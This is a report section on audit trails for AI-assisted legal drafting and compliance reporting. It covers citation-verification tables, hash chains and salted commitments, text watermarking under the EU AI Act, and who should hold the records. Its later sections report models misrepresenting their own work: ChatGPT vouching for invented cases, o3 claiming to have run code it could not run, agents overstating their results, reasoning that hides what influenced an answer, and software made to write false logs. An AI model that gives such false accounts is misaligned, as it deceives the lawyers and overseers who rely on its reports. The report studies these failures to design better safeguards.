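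The entry had to accompany the outline, because even a perfect log at K&L Gates would have begun on 9 April with citations of unknown origin. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose recording handoffs between organisations as separate events. Their proposal is meant for companies that build and deploy AI systems together, but it suits co-counsel equally well. A busy lawyer may forget to write the entry, so the safest rule is to treat every citation as unchecked until somebody puts their name beside it.

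### A record for a motion with three citations

Suppose K. Brandt, a lawyer, asks a judge to inspect an insurer's notes privately, as Lacey's lawyers did. Her drafting software suggests three cases, and she finds another herself. M. Ortiz, a paralegal, helps check them. The people, dates and software in the table are invented. The cases come from the *Lacey* brief, and all are real except *Booth*.

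| Claim | Source | Copy consulted | Tool and version | Checker | Date | Result | Sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege does not cover the underlying facts | *Upjohn v. United States*, 449 U.S. 383, 395 (1981) | Official reports, PDF | Drafting tool, release 8.1 | Ortiz | 10 Nov | Supported: "underlying facts" | Brandt, 12 Nov |
| Courts read privilege narrowly | *National Steel Products v. Superior Court*, 164 Cal. App. 3d 476, 483 (1985) | Westlaw, official page numbers | Drafting tool, release 8.1 | Ortiz | 10 Nov | Draft had an invented quotation at page 489; replaced with "strictly construed", page 483 | Brandt, 12 Nov |
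| Sending information to a lawyer does not make it privileged | *Costco v. Superior Court*, 47 Cal. 4th 725, 735 (2009) | Westlaw, official page numbers | None; Brandt's own search | Brandt | 11 Nov | Supported: "by transmitting it to an attorney" | Brandt, 12 Nov |
| An insurer cannot use privilege to hide bad faith | *Booth v. Allstate*, 198 Cal. App. 3d 1357 (1989) | None found on Westlaw, by number or by name | Drafting tool, release 8.1 | Ortiz | 10 Nov | No such case; sentence removed | Brandt, 12 Nov |

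One more line covers the whole motion: "Ortiz ran a citator on the three remaining cases on 12 November." The citator check should happen on the day of filing, because a court can overrule a case at any time.

*Lacey* shows why the column for the copy matters. In his order of 15 April, Wilner located the "strictly construed" sentence on page 483 of *National Steel*. Three days later Copeland, Keech and Vahedy each swore that they had checked every citation, and each gave page 477. Both pages may support the point, or the lawyers may have used a copy with different numbering. Their statements don't name the copy used for that case, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. For a statute, the entry should also give the version in force on the relevant date. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), on the limits of legal search software, raises a similar question about whether each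 legal claim can be traced to a specific provision and version.

The result column quotes a few words from the page so that a reader can check the entry, which a tick wouldn't allow. The *Costco* row also shows a weakness, because Brandt alone found, checked and approved that case.

### What to file and what to keep

The court needs only a short certificate. Brandt's could read: "Each authority in this motion exists, each quotation is accurate, and each source supports the statement it follows. M. Ortiz and K. Brandt checked them between 10 and 12 November 2026." Judge Arteaga's disclosure order would require more, and he can fine lawyers who don't comply or refer them to the state bar, according to Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In as Fake Citations Persist*. Brandt could take the tool's name from the table, but she would also need to keep the first draft to identify the AI-generated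 passages.

The firm keeps the table in its file and the prompts in a separate one, so that Brandt can hand over the record of her checks without revealing her strategy.

Published templates differ mainly in what each row or form covers. The Law Society of Ontario's checklist *Generative AI* (2025) includes the instruction "Maintain an audit trail". Actionable AI for Law's practitioner newsletter *The AI file note is becoming the whole ballgame* suggests a spreadsheet with one row per task. Its nine columns include the tool, whether the lawyer used confidential information, whether somebody verified the citations, and the reviewer's initials. Bristol Training's *LLM Usage Documentation Form* records every prompt and a copy of the response, which suits many workplaces but would mix the record of a lawyer's checks with her strategy.

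Taranukhin and Shwartz's "warrant card", designed for evaluating the answers of legal AI systems, comes closest to the table above. It lists each consequential claim with its source and the exact passage, grades the support (for example as direct, partial or contradicted), and notes whether the source is binding. *GANDR* (2026) describes drafting software that checks each claim against its cited source and attaches the results, so software could fill in some of the table's columns before a person starts.

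Several features of Brandt's record are this report's proposals, not established practice: the column for the copy, the supporting words, the rows for rejected citations, and the rule that a citation counts as unchecked until someone signs for it.

### A compliance report that recurs every quarter

Companies that report to a regulator every quarter cite few cases. Their errors are more likely to come from the data or from a change in the software.

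Suppose a bank uses a model to sort customer complaints and draft its quarterly report. The draft states that complaints about fees fell by 12%, from 200 in the second quarter to 176 in the third, out of 1,000 complaints in each quarter. Between the two reports, the vendor replaced the model. When an analyst runs the new model on the second quarter's complaints, it classifies 175 of them as fee complaints. Fee complaints had hardly changed, and the reported fall came from the change of model.

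| Field | Entry for the fee complaints figure |
|---|---|
| Data source | Complaints database, exported 2 October, 1,000 rows, with a fingerprint of the file |
| Model and instructions | Release 3.0 with prompt version 11; the last report used release 2.4 |
| Comparison | Release 3.0 finds 175 in the second quarter's file |
| Check by a person | Analyst read 50 complaints chosen at random and agreed with the model on 47 |
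| Change to the draft | "Fell by 12%" became "were almost unchanged" |
| Approval | Head of complaints, 9 October |

The comparison row is also proposed here, and it is the row that reveals the mistake. The other rows draw on published designs. Ojewale and colleagues assign version numbers to prompts, search indexes and safety settings, and record approvals and exceptions alongside technical changes. They point out that without such records, a bank investigating a bad answer from its chatbot has to reconstruct what happened from configuration files and email threads.

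*ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted reviews of research, offers a useful model for recording figures. Reviewers record which fields AI filled in, which a person entered and which someone confirmed at the source. AI may propose descriptive details, such as the country of a study, but a person has to verify any numbers the conclusions depend on. A bank could similarly let software fill in branch names but require a person to check every total.

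Much of the record can carry over from one quarter to the next, which saves time, but staff may be tempted to copy the last quarter's checks too. A separate method sheet could hold the stable parts. The Law Society of Ireland's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Policy*, a template for law firms, has suitable fields for the version, approver, owner and next review date.

Companies also make promises such as "a person checks every figure". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can test such a claim until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding. Here, the company would have to specify which figures and quarters it means and what counts as a check. If a necessary record is missing, Zhao's method gives the verdict "undecidable" and identifies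 the missing record, which is fairer than assuming either that the check happened or that it didn't.

### Making later changes visible

After a judge orders an explanation, a lawyer might be tempted to improve her record. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short, fixed-length number, a kind of fingerprint. With a good function, such as the widely used SHA-256, a tiny change to the text gives a completely different number, and nobody knows how to find two texts with the same one. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

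$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here *e* with the subscript *i* is the text of entry *i*, and the two bars mean joining one text to the next.

In a toy version, each entry is a number, and *H* multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the new entry and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0.

| Entry | As a number | Hash | Hash after someone changes entry 2 to 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
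| 1. Ortiz opens *Upjohn*, supported | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| 2. Ortiz searches for *Booth*, not found | 730 | 974 | 975 |
| 3. Brandt signs off | 158 | 196 | 233 |

Changing the second entry changes every later hash. But Brandt controls the file, so she could replace 974 and 196 with 975 and 233, and the altered chain would look consistent. She could also delete the third entry, because the first two would still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), on screening software for AI-designed genomes, makes the same point and recommends keeping both the last hash and the number of entries somewhere else.

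If Brandt has lodged the number 196 with someone else, the altered chain no longer matches that number. The easiest place to lodge it is in the certificate she files with the court (also this report's own suggestion). This adds one line to the certificate, and the court's docket supplies an independent date. With the toy function, she could still adjust another entry until the chain ended in 196 again, but SHA-256 makes this practically impossible.

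Keeping a hash-chained log takes very little computing time. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) reports about 22 millionths of a second per entry for a log of AI and data processing. Nakrani also altered 2,000 logs by editing, reordering, deleting or inserting entries, and the software detected every change. Nakrani acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could recompute the whole chain, and that the software assumes entries are truthful when recorded.

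A hash chain can verify even when the records in it are false or incomplete. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, made the software that runs a coding agent write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a similar log, excludes completeness from its goals. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a deposited hash does not prove who wrote a record or whether it is true.

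Brandt could therefore type "supported" beside *Upjohn* without opening it, and the chain would preserve the false entry. She could also write the whole table the night before filing, since the lodged hash shows only that the record existed by then. A second record that she doesn't write helps with both problems. In an example from Zhao, an AI agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the mail gateway shows four. For a lawyer, the research database's history could show whether her account opened *Upjohn* on 10 November, though not whether she read it.

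### Depositing a fingerprint without the record

Anyone who reads a hash on a public docket can try to guess the text behind it, even though they can't work backwards from the hash. Suppose an opponent wants to know what Ortiz found for one citation, and Brandt has published the hash of that row alone. With four possible results, five members of staff and 30 dates, there are only 600 likely versions of the row. A laptop could hash them all in well under a second and find the match.

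The remedy is to add a long random number, called a salt, before hashing:

$$c_i = H(r_i \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here *r* is the salt for that row. If it has 128 random bits, the opponent would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ salts for every guess about the text, which no computer can do. Brandt keeps the salts private and builds the chain from the salted hashes instead of the entries. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because she can later reveal the text but can't change it.

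If the judge asks about *National Steel*, Brandt can hand over that row and its salt, along with the salted hashes of the other three rows. The judge can then recompute the chain and compare the result with the docket without reading the other rows. *Agent Flight Recorder* also supports revealing single entries. But the opponent will see that a motion with three citations has a record with four rows, and may ask about the fourth. The judge could still order Brandt to disclose it. If Brandt loses the salts, she can't prove that any row matches the docket.

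### What it costs

Lawyers have to check their citations anyway, so the record adds only the time it takes to write down the result. If each row takes one minute and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, the record costs $200 for a brief with 40 citations. It then pays for itself only if it prevents a penalty as large as the $31,100 in *Lacey* about once in every 155 briefs. A careful lawyer who works alone probably runs a much lower risk.

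A small firm should therefore keep detailed rows only for citations that software supplied or altered, or that came from someone else. One line can cover the rest, so Brandt would not need a separate row for *Costco*. The newsletter's spreadsheet is enough for work that involves no legal authorities. Few small firms need hash chains, because a dated PDF in the firm's document system will satisfy most judges. Chains make more sense for a bank that sends its regulator figures every quarter, or in a dispute where the other side has already accused someone of altering records.

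Fuller records quickly become time-consuming. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a first pass at a warrant card takes 10 to 20 minutes per question, and that legal review adds 20 to 40 minutes for difficult ones. They accept that tasks such as translation and summarising may need lighter records.

For each case, it is enough for a self-represented litigant to record a link to the page she read and the date she read it, though saving a copy is better. This costs nothing if the case is in a free database, and it gives her something to show if the judge asks what she checked. Courts shouldn't make this record compulsory, because that would give people who can barely manage the filing itself another way to fail.

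### When the record becomes a form to fill in

Critics might object that people will complete the table without doing the checks, and that a full table will then make everyone less careful. *Lacey* gives this some support. K&L Gates had strict rules on AI tools but still passed on the false citations, because the rules covered its own lawyers' software and not what arrived by email. Writing about AI agents, Zhao makes the related point that a logged approval proves only that a button was clicked from somebody's account.

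The objection is strong against columns such as "Lawyer review completed" but weaker against a column that requires a quotation from the decision, since anyone can search the decision for it. A model could fill in that column too, though, and a real quotation may still not support the claim. A false entry is at least riskier than a missing one, because it is a dated, written lie rather than a careless omission.

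Spot checks would help more. Suppose Ortiz has invented the results for 10 of 40 citations and Brandt opens five at random before signing. By the same calculation as for the White House report's footnotes, she has about a 78% chance of picking at least one of the 10. If Ortiz has invented only one, the chance falls to 12.5%. Spot checks are therefore likely to expose a habit of inventing results but will usually miss a single lapse, so Brandt should herself read the cases her argument depends on.

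## Whether models should keep or emit the trail themselves

Brandt and Ortiz filled in their record by hand after the drafting software finished. The software could have written much of it, since it received the prompts, ran the searches and produced the sentence citing the invented *Booth* case. That would save time and make it harder for a lawyer to embellish the record afterwards. A judge could rely on some kinds of machine-made record more than others.

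### Four kinds of machine-made record

A self-report is the model's own account of what it did. Suppose Brandt asks her drafting tool where it found *National Steel*, and it outputs "I searched Westlaw and read the opinion." The model generates that sentence the same way it generates the brief, and nothing guarantees that the sentence matches what happened.

A system log comes from the ordinary software around the model. When the model requests a search, that software runs it and can record the query, the time and the results. If the software ran no search, the log will not contain one, even if the model's text describes a search.

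Signed provenance data is a note that the provider adds to a file's metadata with a cryptographic signature, so a reader can check who issued it. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Anthropic attaches such notes to files that Claude creates, but *Provenance, Not Proof*, a comment from the United Nations University, lists only image formats (.svg, .png and .jpg). Lawyers mostly paste text from a chatbot into a word processor, and the note isn't copied with it.

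A statistical watermark is a pattern in the choice of words, which readers can't see but the holder of a secret key can detect.

| Record | What it can show | Whom a reader has to trust | After pasting into a word processor | After heavy editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | What the model wrote about its work | The model | Survives if the user pastes it too | Depends on the editor |
| System log | Prompts, searches, outputs, times | Whoever runs the software | Intact, but nothing in the document points to it | Harder to match to the text |
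| Signed provenance | Which provider's software made or processed the file | The provider | Lost | Lost or no longer valid |
| Watermark | That one provider's model probably chose many of the words | The holder of the key | Survives | Weakens, and a full rewrite removes it |

None of the four shows whether anyone read page 483 of *National Steel*.

### How a watermark gets into a sentence

A model writing "the motion is … denied" may find "therefore" and "thus" equally suitable. Normally a random number settles the choice. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a watermarking model instead derives the number from a secret key and the few words before it. The idea goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In his version, the key and the preceding words give each candidate word *i* a number *r* between 0 and 1, and the model picks the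 word with the largest value of

$$r_i^{\,1/p_i}$$

where *p* is the probability the model gave that word. Each word still comes up with its original probability, so the text looks normal. But the chosen words tend to have high numbers, and anyone with the key can recompute them.

With two equally likely words, the chosen word's number averages 2/3, against 1/2 in text written without the key. Suppose a text contains *n* such choices and *m* of them still stand as the model made them. The expected score, in standard deviations above chance, is then about

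$$z \approx 0.58\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Text without the watermark would score above 4 only about once in 30,000 tries. A document with 200 such choices scores about 8.2 if the model wrote all of it. If a lawyer then rewrites half, the score falls to 4.1, which is still strong evidence. If the lawyer wrote the document and the model corrected five words, the score is about 0.2, which is indistinguishable from chance. These figures only illustrate the principle, because Claude uses a more elaborate method, SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

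The watermark is weaker where only one word is right. A correct case citation leaves no room for it, and legal prose is full of fixed phrases, so a brief probably carries a weaker watermark than an essay of the same length.

*The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, disagrees with critics who say watermarking must make writing worse. She says quality suffers only in very short texts. A contract lawyer might still worry that a watermark will lead the model to use "will" in one clause and "shall" in the next. Ordinary random sampling could cause the same inconsistency, so someone needs to read the contract for it with or without a watermark.

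A more serious problem for legal documents is that the mark reflects how much of the wording Claude chose, not whether Claude changed the meaning. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that people who use Claude only to clean up, translate or format their own drafts could cause them to be marked as AI text. In its explanation, Anthropic confirms this for translation, where Claude chooses every word, but says that light proofreading may leave too little to detect. A witness statement that Claude translated faithfully would therefore carry the mark, while one in which Claude only changed "I think it was maybe nine" to "At approximately 9 p.m." probably would not, although that edit alters the evidence.

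### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, the main law on such marks, requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. Article 50(4) separately requires those who publish certain AI-generated text to label it visibly.

The duty has applied to newly launched systems since 2 August 2026. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the grace period for systems already on the market has just ended, on 2 December.

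The marking duty has exceptions for law enforcement, for standard editing and for changes that don't substantially alter what the user put in. Under the European Commission's guidelines, grammar correction, transcription and translation are exempt, but summaries and rewriting that changes meaning need a mark. Anthropic's watermark on translations therefore goes beyond the guidelines. The guidelines also exempt some business uses, but only if the output is strictly technical, stays with a limited group of professionals and is not meant to leave the company. A draft contract sent to the other side would not qualify.

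A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, sets out technical steps for meeting the duty. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate, so signatories can rely on it to show compliance. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in other ways and may get more requests for information, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. According to Anthropic, the code has around 190 signatories.

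*The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) points out that no single marking technique meets all four of the Act's requirements (effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability). The code therefore usually calls for two layers, typically signed metadata and a watermark. One layer is enough for free-form text, which can't carry metadata. Freshfields' *The final Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the watermark is mandatory for texts longer than 200 tokens, which Uuk's newsletter gives as roughly 150 words. A short email or a single contract clause can therefore go unmarked.

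These rules don't produce an audit trail. The guidelines state that a full history of where content came from and how it changed is not required, and that providers should not process information about the content's creator in order to mark it. The code encourages richer metadata, and PLMJ's *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) lists the suggested fields: the system, the provider, the time, the model version and the type of operation. Those would fill the tool column in Brandt's table, but they are optional, and the metadata is lost when text is pasted.

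The code's requirements for publishers are similarly light. Publishers have to identify the person with editorial responsibility and document how they organise review, but Freshfields notes that they need not record each review. A ministry could follow the code and still be unable to show that anyone had reviewed a particular report.

The European rule affects American courts because Anthropic applies the marks worldwide. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the watermark for models as old as Claude Opus 3, though for several older models it may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. The marks also apply when another company uses Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, so a legal product built on a supported model will produce marked text even if its vendor doesn't want it to. Barnes & Thornburg points out that users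 get no visible label and can't turn the watermark off.

### What legal AI products record

Legal AI products mostly rely on system logs and saved outputs. The file that exposed Howe in *Farris* was probably an export of the tool's output. Westlaw keeps a user's research history for a year. Harvey, a legal AI company, has offered firms ways to export audit logs and the questions their lawyers asked.

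Microsoft's audit records for its Copilot assistant identify the user, the time and the files Copilot drew on, while the text of the prompt is stored elsewhere. This lets a law firm show which documents the software used without revealing a lawyer's thinking.

Products differ in what they keep and for how long, so a firm choosing a tool should find out whether it records the source of each passage and the model version, and whether the firm can export both before the vendor deletes them. The source record matters most because, if the software saves the passages it retrieved, a simple text comparison can show whether a case cited in a draft was among them or came from the model's training.

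### What the model knows that the log doesn't

Some people would go further and have the model write the trail. They argue that the model has information nobody else has and can report it accurately, that readers can check the report, and that the loss of privacy is acceptable.

Surrounding software can record the prompts, searches and retrieved passages without the model's help. The model would need to add only why it chose one case over another and how confident it was that a quotation was right. There is evidence that models have some access to this information. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites research in which models' reports about themselves were causally linked to their internal states. But a model has no information about whether Ortiz later read the case, or whether a partner emailed the outline to another firm.

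### How accurate self-reports are

The weakest step is relying on a model to report accurately on its own work. The lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* asked ChatGPT whether one of its cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that the case could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis. ChatGPT had no access to either database, so it could not have checked.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In most of these cases, then, the reasoning would have misled a reader about why the model chose its answer.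 In legal work, the hint might be an opponent's brief in the prompt. The model could take a case from the brief and then explain the choice by the case's relevance.

Those models are old now, but the problem persists. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the private reasoning of open-weight models, which anyone can inspect, with the answers users see. In 55.4% of cases the reasoning acknowledged the hint and the answer did not. The measure was fairly crude, because it searched for keywords related to the hint. Still, the result suggests that a trail should preserve the reasoning as well as the answer, because a lawyer who saves only the answer loses the more informative record.

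*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to how such studies are interpreted. Reasoning can reflect what drove an answer without mentioning the hint, much as a judge's opinion can be honest without listing every influence. A model may also mention the hint only while double-checking its answer, when the hint had no influence. These are fair objections to calling the models dishonest, but they do less to support using the reasoning as an audit trail, because a judge would often ask about the omitted influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work making this distinction, which finds that a model can seem faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning leaves out key factors.

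Citations raise the same difficulty. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat et al., 2024) estimates that up to 57% of one model's citations were unfaithful, meaning that the model probably had not relied on the cited source, even if the source supported the sentence. This matters less for a brief, since a judge cares whether *Upjohn* supports the claim, not how the software found it. It matters much more for an expert report, because the other side is entitled to know what the opinion is based on.

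A model's report of its own actions can be plainly false. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. Asked for a random prime number, the model said it had generated and tested one in Python. When told the number was not prime, it blamed a copying error. In another conversation it claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT. A lawyer who asked such a model whether it had checked the citations could get a detailed description of a check that never happened.

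Newer models still overstate their work. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the agents' write-ups made the results sound better than they were. The summary of *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". A research write-up leaves more room for exaggeration than a list of cases does, but a model that writes "I verified all authorities" is also summarizing its research, and can easily exaggerate it.

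The system log exposes false reports of actions because it records whether the search or the code ran, but it can't show whether a stated reason was the real one.

### Training models to confess

Developers have tried training models to report more accurately on their own behavior. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version, in which the model gives its main answer and then writes a separate report on whether it broke instructions or took shortcuts. Training rewards the report only for honesty, so admitting a mistake does not reduce the model's reward for the main answer.

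*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives results for a version of GPT-5 on five tests of hallucination:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model reported about 93% of its hallucinations, far better than in *Mata*, where ChatGPT answered the lawyer's questions by saying its invented cases were real. It also wrongly reported hallucinations in about 21% of the answers that had none.

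Suppose those rates held for legal citations, and a model drafted a brief with 40 citations, inventing 6.57% of them as GPT-5.1 did in Liu and colleagues' test. The confession would flag about ten citations, two or three of them invented, and would miss about one invented case in every five or six briefs. The flags would help show what to check first, but looking the cases up works better than asking the model, since the searching agent in the same study caught every non-existent case. The confession rates may also not carry over to legal citations, because the five tests were hard enough to produce hallucinations in over 40% of answers.

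A model's confession can't include an error the model doesn't recognise, such as treating *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which was overruled in 2022, as current law.

*Split Personality Training* describes earlier work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also became readier to admit hidden objectives. Its own method trains an honest "persona" in a small set of extra weights that developers switch on only to question the model. Because those weights are off during normal work, the training can't make the model worse at drafting. A law firm could use something like this to review the whole drafting session and list its weak points, but somebody would have to check the answers because they would still be model output.

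### Can the other side check the marks?

A judge who suspects that Claude wrote a brief can't simply test it. Anthropic's watermark detector is in private preview for regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers and similar bodies, and for some companies checking their own output. Anthropic's examples of eligible users don't include courts or opposing lawyers. PLMJ reports that the code restricts less reliable tools, including watermark detection in free-form text, to specialists. Each provider also has its own key, so a judge would need to try several detectors. The code requires signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a standard interface or a shared detector run by a consortium.

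Even with access, the judge would learn only that Claude was probably involved at some point. The mark doesn't distinguish a brief that Claude wrote from one it heavily edited, and its absence doesn't show that a person wrote the text. Once most briefs carry some AI wording, the mark, like a declaration that nearly everyone makes, does little to tell one brief from another. A model's account of its own reasons is worse, because outsiders have no other record to check it against.

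### Privacy

The privacy risk depends on where the trail goes. Anthropic says its watermark can't be traced to a user, organisation or chat. It would be riskier for the model to report its choices inside the document, because the opponent could read on the day of filing that, for example, the model chose a case to get around a missed deadline. The software should therefore write the trail to a separate file that stays with the firm.

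### Who should hold the trail

The trail could sit with the provider, the firm or a neutral third party, and there are good arguments for each.

A provider's log is hard for a lawyer to alter. It might also have helped Trent Copeland in *Lacey*, who couldn't say which of three tools had produced his false citations. But the provider would then hold clients' confidences, and courts can order it to preserve them, as happened to OpenAI's users. The code allows providers to log their text outputs, as an optional extra, so that others can match a document against them. IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, notes that this needs a registry. For legal work, a searchable registry of everything a model had written would be alarming. Providers also have an interest in what a log shows, since it may show that their software was at fault. *Hearsay*, an experiment that made an agent's software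 write false records, shows that whoever controls that software controls what the log contains.

If the firm holds the trail, it can protect privilege more easily and keep the trail for as long as the case lasts, but it can also change it. Storing the trail with a neutral depositary could reduce that risk, though a full copy there would be one more that could be hacked or subpoenaed.

The firm could keep the log, and the provider could sign each entry as the software writes it. The firm could lodge a fingerprint of the whole log, rather than a full copy, with the court or another third party. This way, Brandt could not invent entries or alter them later, and the provider would not have to store her prompts.

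### Should a model refuse to drop a disclosure?

Users can't opt out of some of these records by asking the model, because the watermark is automatic and a user's request doesn't change the system log. The code also calls for signatories to preserve metadata marks on content that users feed into their systems, and IPTC reports that signatories must forbid users from intentionally stripping such marks. The question of whether a model should leave out a record on request arises for the visible text of the document.

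If a lawyer asks a model to delete "Prepared with generative AI" from a brief, the model should do so. Florida has no rule requiring that line, but the Northern District of Texas does, and a model that knows the brief is going there should mention the rule and still delete the line. The lawyer may have a good reason, such as a judge's order that the model hasn't seen, and she can easily delete the line herself. Refusing would mainly push her to a tool that warns her less. The argument for refusing is that lawyers who rely on unchecked AI text do sometimes hide it, as Heather Hersh did. But a missing label on an accurate brief does little harm.

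In New South Wales, an affidavit has to state that AI did not generate its content. If someone asks a chatbot to write the affidavit and include that statement, the model should refuse to include it, because it has enough information to recognise that the statement is false. It rarely has enough information to judge the other statements it might be asked to certify. It should also refuse to write "I have read every case cited above" when the user has just said that she hasn't.

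The model should remove a warning such as "I could not confirm this citation" if the lawyer says she has checked the case, since she may well have done so. But the log should keep the warning and record when she dismissed it.

AI agents that write to other people face a stricter rule. Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. Under the Commission's guidelines, an agent that manages correspondence or negotiates a contract has to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. The agent should therefore refuse an instruction to pose as a paralegal when emailing the other side. If a lawyer properly reviews the agent's draft and sends it herself, the guidelines treat her as the person communicating, and the email needs no such notice.
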